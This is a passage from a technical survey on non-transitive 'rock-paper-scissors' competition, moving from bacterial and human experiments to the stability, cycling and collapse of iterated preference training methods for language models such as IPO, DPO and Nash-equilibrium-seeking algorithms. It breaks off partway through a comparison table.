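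Suppose B beats A 90 percent of the time, A beats C 70 percent of the time and C beats B 60 percent of the time. The margins over 50 percent are 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, and the equilibrium is 14 percent A, 29 percent B and 57 percent C. C has the largest share even though its win is the narrowest. If B beat A more often, C's share would grow because C beats B. A continuously changing population still circles when it is not at the equilibrium, and Cheung gives the general form of the constant as the product of the shares, each raised to the power of its equilibrium value.

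Marcus Frean and Edward Abraham called this effect "survival of the weakest" in 2001. The formula supports a slightly weaker claim. The option with the narrowest win need not be the most common, but it is never the rarest, because the rarest is always the option that beats it.

In a finite population, random births and deaths push the population from one loop to another until one type dies out. One of the remaining two then beats the other and takes over. *Zero-one survival behavior of cyclically competing species* (2008) shows that in a large population, the weakest type almost certainly survives. *Survival behavior in the cyclic Lotka-Volterra model* (2017) finds that this rule holds only with three types and more than about 100 individuals. With fewer than about 20 individuals, the type most likely to survive is the one that is not involved in the most one-sided contest.

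Biologists at Stanford and Yale tested such a cycle in 2002 with three strains of the bacterium *E. coli*. One strain produced a toxin, one was sensitive to it, and one was resistant. The toxin killed the sensitive strain, the sensitive strain outgrew the resistant one because resistance slows growth, and the resistant strain outgrew the producer because making the toxin slows growth even more. The researchers grew the mixture in shaken flasks and on plates, moving a sample to fresh food every day for a week, or about 66 generations.

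All three strains survived on plates where each transfer preserved the pattern of patches. In the flasks, only the resistant strain remained at detectable levels. The same happened on plates when the researchers scrambled the pattern at each transfer, so the mixing caused the difference, not the liquid. Patches protect the strains that would otherwise die out because each strain can invade only its neighbours, and as it does, the strain that beats it is already invading its territory. *Zero-one survival behavior of cyclically competing species* estimates that the resistant strain was the weakest of the three, and the theory predicts that the weakest survives.

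Growing on a surface does not guarantee that all three types coexist. The 2002 plates began with separate colonies. In the experiments of *Chemical warfare and survival strategies in bacterial range expansions*, a droplet containing equal numbers of three such strains spread across a plate, and the sensitive strain died out. Coexistence also depends on movement. In the simulations of *Mobility promotes and jeopardizes biodiversity in rock–paper–scissors games* (Reichenbach, Mobilia and Frey, 2007), all three types coexist when individuals move slowly, but only one survives above a certain mobility.

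Liao, Miano and colleagues (2020), in *Survival of the weakest in non-transitive asymmetric interactions*, point out that a week is too short to show lasting coexistence. They built three strains that each produced a different toxin, and measured their strengths in pairs. The strongest strain eliminated the strain it beats in under five days, and the weakest took seven. When they put all three on plates at five densities, the weakest strain took over at four of them, and all three survived the full 30 days at the fifth.

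The weakest strain was also the one that attacked the strongest strain, so either fact could explain its success. To separate them, Liao and colleagues swapped the immunity genes, which reversed the direction of the cycle but left the toxins' strengths unchanged. The weakest strain won again. It attacked its victim so slowly that the victim had time to eliminate the third strain, which left the weakest strain facing only the victim, an opponent it could beat. In the reversed cycle, the equilibrium formula would give the largest share to a different strain, the one that attacked the strongest strain. A type's equilibrium share is therefore a poor guide to whether it will be the last one left. Liao's team ran each condition only once, and in their simulations the strain of intermediate strength sometimes won.

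### Cycles among people

Human experiments allow researchers to set the payoffs, which matter a great deal. Suppose a win pays $g$, a loss costs $l$ and a tie pays nothing. The replicator equation then gives

$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln(abc) = (g-l)\,\bigl(1 - 3(ab+bc+ca)\bigr).$$

The last bracket is zero when the shares are equal and positive otherwise. If a win adds more to a player's payoff than a loss subtracts, the product grows and the population spirals in to the equilibrium. If a loss subtracts more, the population spirals out. It loops endlessly only when the two amounts are equal, which makes the game zero-sum.

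Cason, Friedman and Hopkins (2013), in *Cycles and Instability in a Rock-Paper-Scissors Population Game*, tested games on both sides of that line. In each of 11 sessions, eight students played against their group's average choice in three-minute periods, while a coloured map showed which choices would currently earn the most. All the games had the same equilibrium, with 25 percent on each of two options and 50 percent on the third. When students could adjust their choices continuously but slowly, the groups' choices moved in clear cycles, typically about ten per period. When the researchers reversed the cycle in the payoffs, the choices cycled in the opposite direction.

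The cycles were wider in the unstable games, as predicted, but they persisted in the stable game too, where in theory they should die out. Average choices in the stable game were still close to the equilibrium, at 24, 27 and 50 percent with slow adjustment. In the unstable games, the averages were closer to those of a predicted cycle than to the equilibrium, so the result for time averages in zero-sum games does not hold in every game with a cycle.

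Cason and colleagues found no clear cycles in the stable game when all the students had to choose at the same moments. *A Comment on "Cycles and Instability in a Rock-Paper-Scissors Population Game"* (2013) reports significant cycles in those sessions too, after correcting two errors in the counting method.

Wang, Xu and Zhou (2014), in *Social cycling and conditional responses in the Rock-Paper-Scissors game*, support the correction with a larger experiment. They had 360 students play 300 rounds of ordinary rock-paper-scissors in groups of six, paired at random each round. A loss paid nothing, a tie paid 1, and a win paid 1.1, 2, 4, 9 or 100, depending on the group. When a win pays 2, the game is equivalent to a zero-sum one, and when it pays more, the cycles should die out. But the groups averaged between 1.8 and 3.1 net laps per 100 rounds at every payoff, and they cycled slightly faster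 in the second half.

The cycle was not visible in the students' overall choices, which were 36 percent rock, 33 percent paper and 32 percent scissors, close to the equilibrium. It showed up only when Wang and colleagues followed the group from round to round. They explain it by how players responded to the previous round. Players tended to repeat a choice that had just won and, at most of the payoffs tested, to switch in a particular direction after a loss. A model based on those measured habits predicted the speed of the cycles well. The group could cycle without the students learning which option was currently best, so a cycle by itself is weak evidence for the replicator equation.

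### What carries over to a language model

A preference game is zero-sum, so it sits exactly on the borderline between spiralling in and spiralling out, and which happens depends on the details of training. For example, large steps make the model spiral out, while a penalty that pulls it towards a fixed reference policy can damp the cycle.

Some methods closely match the equations. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) shows how one method for training language models, Self-Play Preference Optimization, can be described as multiplying probabilities in the way shown above. But the match is exact only if training can change each answer's probability separately. A neural network uses the same parameters for all its answers, so making one answer more likely also changes the probabilities of others. *Beyond Mode-Seeking RL* (2026) adds that the replicator equation is an idealisation even without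 shared parameters. Ordinary gradient training also scales each answer's push by its current probability, so a rare answer that wins most of its comparisons recovers more slowly than the equation predicts.

A single model trained by self-play lacks the protection that patches gave the bacteria, because each new answer competes with answers drawn from the model's whole current distribution, as in the shaken flask. Copies of a model that train separately and meet only occasionally would be more like the bacteria on the plate, and developers of game-playing systems have used populations of agents partly for this reason.

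Extinction also works differently in language models. A model's probability for an answer never reaches exactly zero, but on-policy training can only reward answers that the model produces. If an answer's probability falls to 0.1 percent and the model gives eight answers to each prompt, that answer has about a 0.8 percent chance of appearing. The outward spiral can therefore remove an answer from training long before it would return under the equations. The survival-of-the-weakest rule is also a less reliable guide to which answer would remain, because it holds for three competitors and a prompt can have thousands of possible answers.

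A lizard population is never at its long-run average, but a developer can create a policy with a model's average probabilities by saving every version and picking one at random to answer each prompt. In a zero-sum game with small enough steps, this policy is close to the equilibrium, even if every saved version is easy to beat.

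## When does repeated preference training settle, circle or collapse?

Repeated preference training settles when each round changes the model only a little and pulls it back towards a fixed reference policy. If the updates are strong or the reference moves with the model, the policy circles when the preferences form a cycle, and puts nearly all its probability on one answer when they rank the answers consistently. Chen and colleagues prove this for a simplified process and see the same behaviour in simulations. No published run seems to show saved versions of a real language model beating one another in a cycle, but the runs that might have shown this lasted only three or four rounds.

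### One round of training

Chen and colleagues start from Identity Preference Optimization (IPO). For each comparison, IPO trains the model to raise the winner's log-probability, relative to the reference policy, by $\beta/2$ more than the loser's. When the judge gives mixed verdicts on a pair, these adjustments partly cancel. With one prompt and a fixed list of answers, the exact result is the multiplicative update rule given earlier.

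They then repeat the round many times. Three settings control how it works:

- $\alpha$, from 0 to 1, is how far the reference policy follows the current model. At 0 the reference never changes, and at 1 it is always the latest model.
- $\lambda$, from 0 to 1, is the share of on-policy sampling. The other rival answers come from a fixed source $\pi_0$, such as an old model.
- $\beta$ is the strength of the update. DPO software usually uses "beta" for the inverse of this number, so a beta of 0.1 there is $\beta = 10$ here.

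In round $t$ the rivals come from the mixture $\mu_t = \lambda\pi_t + (1-\lambda)\pi_0$, and the new policy is

$$\pi_{t+1,i} \;\propto\; \pi_{t,i}^{\alpha}\;\pi_{\text{ref},i}^{1-\alpha}\; \exp\Bigl(\beta \sum_j P_{ij}\,\mu_{t,j}\Bigr).$$

Developers often choose $\alpha = 1$. In iterated training, the current model typically becomes the reference for the next round, as *TPMM-DPO* (2026) describes. In the basic update in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (2024), $\alpha$ and $\lambda$ both equal 1.

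### How a cycle turns the policy

Suppose B beats A, C beats B and A beats C, but the judge picks each winner with probability $\tfrac12 + a$ instead of every time. Suppose also that the fixed reference and the fixed source both give each answer a third of the time. If the model does the same, every answer wins half its comparisons and nothing changes. The outcome of training then depends on whether a model that starts slightly off this even mix returns to it.

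Write the three probabilities as $\tfrac13 + \delta_A$, $\tfrac13 + \delta_B$ and $\tfrac13 + \delta_C$, where the deviations are small and add up to zero. A round of training does two things to them. Mixing the current model with the even reference keeps a fraction $\alpha$ of each deviation. The judge then adds a push that depends on the other two answers. A gains from a surplus of C and suffers from a surplus of B, so its win rate is $\tfrac12 + \lambda a(\delta_C - \delta_B)$. Multiplying A's probability, which is close to a third, by the exponential of $\beta$ times this advantage gives

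$$\delta_A' = \alpha\,\delta_A + \frac{\beta\lambda a}{3}(\delta_C - \delta_B),$$

and the same pattern holds for B and C.

The three deviations form an arrow in a plane, with the even mix at the origin. The judge's push points along $(\delta_C-\delta_B,\ \delta_A-\delta_C,\ \delta_B-\delta_A)$. Multiplying each entry by the matching deviation and adding up the results gives zero, so the push is at right angles to the arrow. It moves the policy around the even mix, not towards it. Before the factor $\beta\lambda a/3$, this sideways arrow is $\sqrt3$ times as long as the original. The new arrow is therefore the longest side of a right-angled triangle, and by Pythagoras each round multiplies the deviation by

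$$\sqrt{\alpha^2 + \frac{a^2\beta^2\lambda^2}{3}}$$

and turns it by an angle whose tangent is $a\beta\lambda/(\sqrt3\,\alpha)$. If $\alpha^2 + a^2\beta^2\lambda^2/3$ exceeds 1, the deviation grows and the even mix is unstable. This is the condition that Chen and colleagues derive.

With $a = 0.3$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, the policy becomes unstable when $\beta\lambda$ exceeds 5. With $\alpha = 1$, no value of $\beta\lambda$ keeps it stable, because any sideways push makes the arrow longer. The table gives the behaviour near the even mix for several settings. In the first row, the judge always picks the same winner, as in the seven-round example at the start.

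| $\alpha$ | $\beta\lambda$ | $a$ | Change in deviation per round | Turn per round | Rounds per circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.5 | +15% | 30° | 12 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.3 | +1.5% | 10° | 37 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.05 | +0.04% | 1.7° | 218 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.3 | −8% | 11° | 33 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.3 | none | 60° | 6 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.3 | −47% | 19° | 19 |

If the judge picks each winner only 55 percent of the time, the policy is still unstable at $\alpha = 1$, but deviations grow so slowly that a developer would need hundreds of rounds to notice. Adding a little anchoring, by lowering $\alpha$ to 0.9, makes deviations shrink instead, by about 94 percent in one circuit.

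The formula describes only small deviations from the even mix. When $\alpha$ is 1, a larger deviation keeps spiralling outwards until some answers almost disappear, as in the populations that update in rounds. When $\alpha$ is below 1, the pull of the reference keeps every answer's probability above some minimum. The even mix is then also the only resting point, so a policy that spirals away from it keeps circling.

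### When training is sure to settle

Chen and colleagues also give a condition that guarantees convergence for any table of preferences and any starting policy:

$$\alpha + \frac{\beta\lambda}{2}\,\bigl\| P - \tfrac12 \bigr\| < 1.$$

The double bars stand for the spectral norm, the largest factor by which the table of winning margins can stretch a list of numbers. The proof compares two runs that start from different policies. Under this condition, every round shrinks the distance between the two policies by at least a fixed factor, so all runs converge to the same policy.

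For the three-answer cycle, the norm is $\sqrt3\,a$. With $a = 0.3$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, training is sure to settle if $\beta\lambda$ is below about 1.9. If $\beta\lambda$ is between 1.9 and 5, small deviations die out, but the theorem does not cover large ones.

The guarantee weakens as the number of answers grows. If a developer knows only that there are $K$ answers, the norm could be as large as $(K-1)/2$. With 100 answers and $\alpha = 0.5$, the condition requires $\beta\lambda$ below 0.02, and a language model can give far more than 100 answers. The norm depends on consistent preferences as well as cyclic ones, although Chen and colleagues describe it as a measure of how much a table can induce cycling. For example, a table with two answers cannot contain a cycle, but its norm is above zero whenever the judge prefers one of them.

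### Collapse onto one answer

Preferences are strongly transitive when the answers can be ranked so that each one does at least as well as those below it against every possible rival. Training then has no cycle to follow, but the effects of repeated updates can still build up.

Suppose there are only two answers, X and Y, and the judge prefers X 70 percent of the time. X's win rate is then 0.2 higher than Y's, whichever answer they are compared with. With $\beta = 1$, each round adds 0.2 to the logarithm of the odds of X over Y, and if $\alpha$ is 1, these increases accumulate without decay. A model that starts at 50 percent X reaches 88 percent after 10 rounds and 99.8 percent after 30. If the judge preferred X only 51 percent of the time, reaching the same percentages would take 20 times as many rounds.

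With $\alpha$ below 1, each round also removes a fraction $1-\alpha$ of the accumulated change in log-odds, which settle at $0.2\,\beta/(1-\alpha)$ above those of the reference. If the reference gives X half the time and $\beta = 1$, the policy ends at 60 percent X when $\alpha$ is 0.5, 88 percent when it is 0.9, and 98 percent when it is 0.95. Chen and colleagues prove more generally that the policy converges to the top answer alone when $\alpha = 1$, and that with $\alpha$ below 1 it gets arbitrarily close to that if $\beta/(1-\alpha)$ is large enough.

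In one sense this outcome is correct, because an answer that beats every rival is also the Nash equilibrium. But it is harmful because the policy treats a 51 percent preference the same as a 99 percent one. Even if the judge's slight preference comes from taste or error, the model follows it every time.

### Why the same settings cause both problems

The connection is easier to see if we follow the update back through earlier rounds. For a model that starts at the fixed reference,

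$$\ln\frac{\pi_{t,i}}{\pi_{\text{ref},i}} = \beta\,\bigl(w_{t-1,i} + \alpha\,w_{t-2,i} + \alpha^2\,w_{t-3,i} + \dots\bigr) + \text{constant},$$

where $w_{t-1,i}$ is the answer's win rate in the latest round and the constant is the same for every answer. The policy is a record of past win rates, and $\alpha$ sets how quickly old rounds fade. At $\alpha = 0.5$ a win rate from ten rounds earlier has almost no effect, while at $\alpha = 1$ it counts as much as the newest one.

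When the judge ranks answers consistently, all these past pushes favour the same answer, so strong updates and a long memory lead to collapse. When the judge's preferences form a cycle, the old pushes favour an answer that used to win but has since become too common. They keep making it more likely after it has started losing, which carries the policy past the even mix. A single model could therefore circle on some prompts and collapse on others.

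On-policy sampling is necessary for circling, because win rates against a fixed source of rivals never change. Chen and colleagues also list it among the causes of collapse, but the evidence for that is weak. It makes no difference in the example of X and Y. In their appendix, where they vary $\lambda$ separately, more on-policy sampling led to slightly *less* concentrated final policies. The simulations in their main text vary the product $\beta\lambda$ with $\lambda$ fixed at one half, so they show the effect of $\beta$ rather than $\lambda$.

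### What anchoring costs

Anchoring to a fixed reference prevents complete collapse, and it stops the circling if the updates are weak enough. But the model then keeps some of the reference's faults. For example, if the reference gives the better answer X only 1 percent of the time, training with $\beta = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.9$ settles with X at 7 percent, even though the judge prefers X 70 percent of the time. Chen and colleagues write that the choice of reference has little influence on collapse because repeated rounds dilute it. That is true at $\alpha = 1$, but when $\alpha$ is below 1 the reference's influence never fades, because it enters again in every round.

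When preferences form a cycle, training can settle on a policy that is still easy to beat. Suppose the reference policy that anchors the model answers A 60 percent of the time and B and C 20 percent each, and the judge always picks the same winner in each pair. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = \lambda = 1$, the theorem guarantees convergence, and the policy settles at 54 percent A, 30 percent B and 16 percent C. An opponent who always answers B beats this policy 69 percent of the time. The same opponent beats the untrained reference 70 percent of the time, so training barely reduces the weakness.

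Fixing the source of rivals has a drawback too. If all the rivals came from that same 60-20-20 mixture and $\alpha$ were 1, the model would converge to always answering B, the best reply to the mixture, and would then lose every comparison with C.

### What carries over to DPO

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a more widely used method, treats the policy's own changes in log-probability as Bradley-Terry scores and fits them to the judge's choices. It has no simple exact solution, but Chen and colleagues find the same kinds of behaviour. For the three-answer cycle, their condition for circling becomes

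$$\alpha^2 + \frac{16\,a^2\beta^2\lambda^2}{3} \ge 1.$$

The 16 comes from the slope of the Bradley-Terry curve. Near 50 percent, a one-point lead in score changes the win probability by about 25 percentage points, so under DPO a winning margin of $a$ corresponds to a score difference of about $4a$. Near a tie, DPO's updates are therefore four times as large as IPO's at the same $\beta$. With $a = 0.3$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, the threshold for $\beta\lambda$ falls from 5 to 1.25.

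The guarantee of convergence is much weaker for DPO. It requires some rivals from a fixed source, and even in the three-answer case with half the rivals from a uniform source and $\alpha = 0.5$, it covers only values of $\beta$ below about 0.007. This limit is so low mostly because the proof is cautious. DPO has an advantage when the judge follows a Bradley-Terry model exactly, because its solution then does not depend on which answers the judge compares, and so the share of on-policy sampling stops mattering.

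### Simulations with scored answers

To test the theory on less tidy preferences, Chen and colleagues used HelpSteer, an NVIDIA dataset of 35,331 model answers with human scores for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They took four answers to each of 7,497 prompts. For every pair of answers, they picked one of the five attributes at random and used the Bradley-Terry formula to turn the difference in scores into a preference. Of the resulting preference tables, one per prompt, 118 contained a cycle and 4,924 were strongly transitive. They left out the remaining third.

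The random choice of attribute helps create the cycles. The simulated judge might compare A with B on verbosity, B with C on correctness, and A with C on coherence, and it never changes the attribute for a given pair. A judge who added up the five scores would rank the four answers, so their preferences could not form a cycle. The 118 tables are therefore weak evidence about how often people's preferences form cycles. The cycles in the tables are also strong, because every preference that is not a tie is at least 73 percent, whereas the cycles that Xu and colleagues measured in GPT-4-Turbo were most common among closely matched answers.

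They ran the update on each table for 3,000 rounds, starting from an even mix. In the cyclic tables, the policy barely swung when the updates were weak. The swings grew on average as $\alpha$ or $\beta\lambda$ increased, but differed widely between tables. In the transitive tables, the same increases removed almost all of the policy's variety. The pattern remained when they estimated each preference from only five simulated votes. In the DPO version, circling depended mostly on $\beta$ and $\lambda$ and little on $\alpha$.

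One of their illustrations does not fit the theory. They report that a cyclic table oscillates without converging at $\alpha = 0.9$ and $\beta\lambda = 0.4$, and also at $\alpha = 0.45$ and $\beta\lambda = 8$. The table, printed in the appendix, has a three-answer cycle with $a = 0.231$ and a weaker fourth answer. The second pair of settings is well inside the unstable region, but at the first pair the three-answer formula predicts that deviations shrink by about 10 percent a round, and including the fourth answer hardly changes this. The 0.4 may be a misprint for 4.0, which would make the policy unstable. The appendix has no run at the first pair to check this against, and its example of strong oscillation at $\alpha = 0.9$ uses $\beta\lambda = 8$.

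In all of these experiments by Chen and colleagues, each policy was a list of four probabilities rather than a language model, and every round reached its exact optimum.

### Evidence from trained language models

Some evidence from real models suggests that a moving reference lets the effects of training build up over rounds. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, gave models a trait such as superstitious optimism or a mystical, effusive tone, then ran repeated rounds of DPO. They used no judge and always treated the latest model's answers as winners and the original model's as losers. When each round continued from the previous model (corresponding to $\alpha = 1$), these two traits grew stronger over the rounds, in some runs until they reached an extreme. When each round restarted from the original model (corresponding to $\alpha = 0$), the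 traits mostly did not grow. The one exception combined a constant learning rate with a large dataset, and the growth stopped after the second round.

This differs somewhat from the collapse that Chen and colleagues describe. As the traits grew, the models' answers at first became less predictable, and became more predictable only in runs where coherence broke down badly. The rule that newer answers always win also differs from judging by fixed preferences.

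Circling is harder to detect because each version beats the one just before it. In the seven-round example, the sixth version beats the original 57 percent of the time, the seventh 49 percent and the eighth 41 percent. Near the even mix, new versions keep beating a given earlier version until the policy has moved half a circuit from it, which takes about 18 rounds at 37 rounds per circuit.

No published run of a language model seems to show such a reversal. *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* reports that newer versions beat older ones over three rounds of training with each of three methods, including DPO and IPO. Either real progress or the first part of a slow circuit would produce that result. At a common DPO setting equivalent to $\beta = 10$, the formulas predict a full circuit in only four or five rounds for a cycle with $a = 0.3$. But they assume that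 every round trains to its exact optimum, and real runs usually stop well short of that. Averaging over prompts could also hide a circuit. If only 3 percent of prompts have cyclic preferences, steady gains on the others will dominate the overall win rate.

Noise, forgetting and overfitting to the judge can all make benchmark scores rise and fall between rounds, so such changes are not evidence of circling. In *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026), one method's scores on the two AlpacaEval measures fell in the second of three rounds and recovered in the third, and another's Arena-Hard score fell from 52.4 to 50.8 in the last round. Over four rounds of self-play in *Magnetic Preference Optimization* (2024), some benchmarks improved and others declined. *TPMM-DPO* attributes unstable performance to noisy preferences, which distort one model and then, through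 the moving reference, the next.

The closest thing to circling comes from a different kind of self-play. In *R-Diverse*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) studied systems in which one model writes reasoning questions and another learns to solve them. In an earlier system, R-Zero, the question-writer is penalized for repetition within the current batch but not for repeating questions from earlier rounds. The measured penalty fell during training, yet new questions increasingly resembled old ones, which Li and colleagues call "cross-iteration mode cycling". R-Zero's gains typically stalled or reversed after three rounds. Li and colleagues added a memory of past questions and a measure of similarity based on the reasoning each question requires, and the new system kept improving for five rounds. Old kinds of question clearly returned, but rising similarity does not show that they returned in a regular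 order, and no judge compared the saved versions of either model with one another.

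## What do methods that seek the Nash equilibrium guarantee?

Methods that seek the Nash equilibrium guarantee that training approaches it under idealised conditions. With some methods, only the average of all versions of the model approaches the equilibrium. With others, the final version does, but usually the equilibrium is that of a game modified by a penalty for moving away from the reference policy. Real training meets few of the conditions in the proofs, and most reported improvements come from tests that could not detect a cycle.

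Nearly all these methods start from the multiplicative update of the earlier sections. With $\eta$ for the step size (previously $\beta$) and $\tau$ for the strength of the penalty, it becomes

$$\pi_{t+1,i} \;\propto\; \pi_{t,i}^{\,1-\eta\tau}\;\pi_{\text{ref},i}^{\,\eta\tau}\;e^{\eta P(i \succ \pi_t)},$$

where $P(i \succ \pi_t)$ is answer $i$'s win rate against the current model. This is the rule of Chen and colleagues with $\alpha = 1-\eta\tau$ and all rivals drawn from the current model. At $\tau = 0$ the policy spirals outwards when preferences form a cycle. The methods differ in how they stop the spiral or make it harmless.

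### Averaging over all versions

SPO, the method of Swamy and colleagues, uses the update with $\tau = 0$, which lets the policy cycle, and returns an equal mixture of every version to average out the cycling. The proof works for any learning rule with low regret. In general, the error falls as $1/\sqrt{T}$ after $T$ rounds, so getting within one percentage point takes on the order of 10,000 rounds. If one answer beats all the others by a margin at least as large as any between those others, the error falls as $1/T$, and 100 rounds may be enough.

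One of their experiments shows the difference between the average and the last version. They trained a simulated four-legged robot with a judge that preferred finishing positions slightly further round a circle, so every direction lost to another. During training, the robot's finishing position moved in full circles. The average covered all directions, as the equilibrium requires, but at any point in training the robot was heading in one particular direction.

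SPPO, a method with almost the same name, applies this update to language models. According to the survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), the model generates several answers to a prompt and the judge estimates how often each beats the others. Training then raises or lowers each answer's log probability in proportion to how far its win rate is above or below one half.

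*Direct Nash Optimization* (Rosset, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) aims at the same update but trains on pairs of answers, fitting the difference between their changes in log-probability to the difference between their win rates. The theoretical form of the method (DNO) also returns a mixture of all versions of the model, which Rosset and colleagues call unrealistic to deploy.

The main difficulty in using the average of many saved versions is memory. Picking one version at random for each prompt takes no more computation than using a single model. But a model with 70 billion parameters fills about 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so 200 versions fill 28 terabytes, and the server must either keep them all ready or load one for each request. Averaging the parameters doesn't solve this, because a network with averaged parameters does not produce the average of the networks' probabilities.

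The practical versions of SPO and DNO therefore return the single version that does best on validation data, and the convergence proof does not cover that version. DNO also guarantees that each round, if carried out exactly, beats the version before it, but the earlier examples showed that a model that cycles does that too. In practice, DNO differs little from repeated DPO. The model writes several answers, GPT-4 adds one and ranks them all, and training uses only pairs with a large gap. This raised a 7-billion-parameter model's length-controlled win rate against GPT-4-Turbo on AlpacaEval from 7 to 33 percent. Much of that gain could come from learning from a stronger model's answers, even if there were no cycles. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026) has since examined the method in a separate empirical study.

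Averaging is easy when it happens at answer time. In *Inference-Time Nash Alignment*, Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang (2026) leave the model unchanged, draw several answers to each prompt, have a judge compare every pair, and compute the equilibrium of the resulting small table of preferences. A policy is then a short list of probabilities, one for each answer, so an average over hundreds of rounds takes almost no storage. In their tests the method clearly improved on the original model, and on a summarisation task it matched a fine-tuned one.

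### A penalty that gives the game a single equilibrium

Munos and colleagues change the game itself. Each player pays $\tau$ times the KL divergence between its policy and the reference policy. For any $\tau$ above zero, the penalised game has exactly one equilibrium, which satisfies

$$\pi_i \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref},i}\; e^{P(i \succ \pi)/\tau}.$$

The penalty also makes the circling die out if the steps are small enough. If the reference is an even mix and the judge always picks the same winner in each pair of the three-answer cycle, the stability condition from the previous section allows steps of up to about 2.1 when $\tau = 0.1$, but only 0.24 when $\tau = 0.01$.

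In exchange, the equilibrium moves towards the reference. Suppose the reference gives A 60 percent of the time and B and C 20 percent each. Solving the equation gives these policies:

| $\tau$ | A | B | C | Best opponent's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 54% | 30% | 16% | 69% |
| 0.1 | 36% | 38% | 26% | 55% |
| 0.01 | 33% | 34% | 33% | 50.4% |

The first row is the easy-to-beat policy from the discussion of anchoring. In that example, training found the exact equilibrium, but the game gave more weight to staying near the reference than to winning.

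Nash-MD, the algorithm of Munos and colleagues, changes the update so that the model plays not against itself but against a blend of itself and the reference policy, proportional to $\pi_t^{1-\eta\tau}\pi_{\text{ref}}^{\eta\tau}$. With a suitable schedule of shrinking steps, the KL divergence between the penalised equilibrium and the model after $T$ rounds is at most $8/(\tau^2(T+1))$. At $\tau = 0.1$, this bound falls below 0.1 after about 8,000 rounds, and a penalty ten times weaker requires a hundred times as many. The bound describes the worst case, and training may converge much faster. Other researchers have shown that the ordinary penalised update also converges, but their proven rate, unlike that of Nash-MD, depends on how rare the reference policy's rarest answer is.

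In the summarisation experiment, PaLM 2 Large compared the trained models. Nash-MD with a small weight on the reference in the blend beat pure self-play in 59 percent of comparisons, a model trained only against the fixed reference in 84 percent, and two models trained against a running average of their own past parameters in 61 and 73 percent. All the Nash methods used the same untuned settings, and nobody checked whether the self-play model had cycled, so the blend may have helped for reasons other than preventing cycling.

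*Iterative Nash Policy Optimization* (INPO, 2024) seeks the same penalised equilibrium with less judging. It needs only the judge's preference between each pair of the model's answers, not an estimate of each answer's win rate. Its guarantee also covers the final version of the policy, but assumes that the policy stays close to the reference throughout training.

### Anchors that move

A developer who wants an equilibrium of the original game can keep updating the reference policy. *Magnetic Preference Optimization* (MPO) solves the penalised game, makes the solution the new reference policy, and solves the game again. Each solution is closer to an equilibrium of the original game than the previous one, and the sequence converges to such an equilibrium. In the example with $\tau = 0.5$, the first stage ends at 54 percent A, 30 percent B and 16 percent C, and the second at 43, 41 and 16 percent.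 The best opponent's win rate against the policy falls from 69 to 64 percent.

The earlier result that a moving reference causes circling applies when the reference moves every round, because the model then responds to its previous policy. MPO keeps the anchor fixed until the policy has settled, and a settled policy is a response to itself. Near the even mix, an ordinary round with $\eta = 2$ and no penalty multiplies the deviation by 1.15, while a whole MPO stage with $\tau = 1/2$ divides it by 1.15. A weaker penalty makes each stage more effective but harder to solve. The proof gives a convergence rate for each stage but not for the whole sequence of stages.

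Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025), in *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, use two anchors, the fixed original reference and the policy from the end of the previous stage. The second anchor keeps each stage short and stable (a proximal step), while the first ensures that the method still ends at the penalised equilibrium. Their practical version, Nash Prox, replaces the second anchor with a running average of the model's parameters, which removes the need to decide when each stage ends.

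Most proofs in this field assume that each answer's probability can be adjusted separately. Tiapkin and colleagues analyse policies whose answers share parameters, as in a neural network. They first show that plain self-play by gradient steps is equivalent to an online form of IPO. The final policy from this self-play converges if the penalty is strong enough relative to how sharply the policy responds to changes in its parameters. The proximal step removes that condition.

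### Looking one step ahead

Extragradient methods take a trial step, see which answers would win against the resulting policy, and then go back and take the real step using those win rates. Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025), in *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)*, write the two steps as

$$\hat\pi_i \propto \pi_{t,i}^{\,1-\eta\tau}\,\pi_{\text{ref},i}^{\,\eta\tau}\,e^{\eta P(i\succ\pi_t)}, \qquad \pi_{t+1,i} \propto \pi_{t,i}^{\,1-\eta\tau}\,\pi_{\text{ref},i}^{\,\eta\tau}\,e^{\eta P(i\succ\hat\pi)}.$$

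The three-answer cycle with $\tau = 0$ and $\eta = 2$ shows the effect of the look-ahead alone. If the policy starts at 60 percent A and 20 percent each of B and C, the win rates of A, B and C are 50, 70 and 30 percent. Multiplying the three probabilities by $e^{1.0}$, $e^{1.4}$ and $e^{0.6}$ and rescaling gives a trial policy of 58 percent A, 29 percent B and 13 percent C. Against that policy, A wins 42 percent of the time, B 73 percent and C 35 percent. The real step starts again from the original policy and applies these new win rates, which gives 52 percent A, 32 percent B and 15 percent C.

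An ordinary round would have stopped at the trial policy. The look-ahead treats C better because it takes into account that B is about to become more common, and C beats B. This small correction bends the path inwards, and over several rounds it adds up:

| | A | B | C | Best opponent's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60% | 20% | 20% | 70% |
| 7 ordinary rounds | 3% | 46% | 51% | 71% |
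| 7 look-ahead rounds | 31% | 25% | 44% | 60% |

Near the even mix, an ordinary round with these settings increases the deviation by 15 percent, and a look-ahead round reduces it by 12 percent. But a look-ahead round uses the judge twice. Optimistic methods avoid most of the extra judging by reusing the latest win rates as a forecast. ONPO, from *Improving LLM General Preference Alignment via Optimistic Online Mirror Descent* (2025), is one such method.

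With a penalty, EGPO's final version approaches the penalised equilibrium geometrically, meaning that a bound on the error shrinks by a fixed fraction each round. If the penalty is tiny and the reference policy gives every answer equally often, it also comes close to the original equilibrium. But the proof requires $\eta$ to be at most $1/(\tau + 2n + 1)$, where $n$ is the number of possible answers. With 1,000 answers and $\tau = 0.1$, halving the bound would take about 14,000 rounds.

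The table compares the guarantees, mostly as Zhou and colleagues list them.

| Method | Device | What converges | Game | Proven speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPO, SPPO | averaging | average | original | $1/\sqrt{T}$ |
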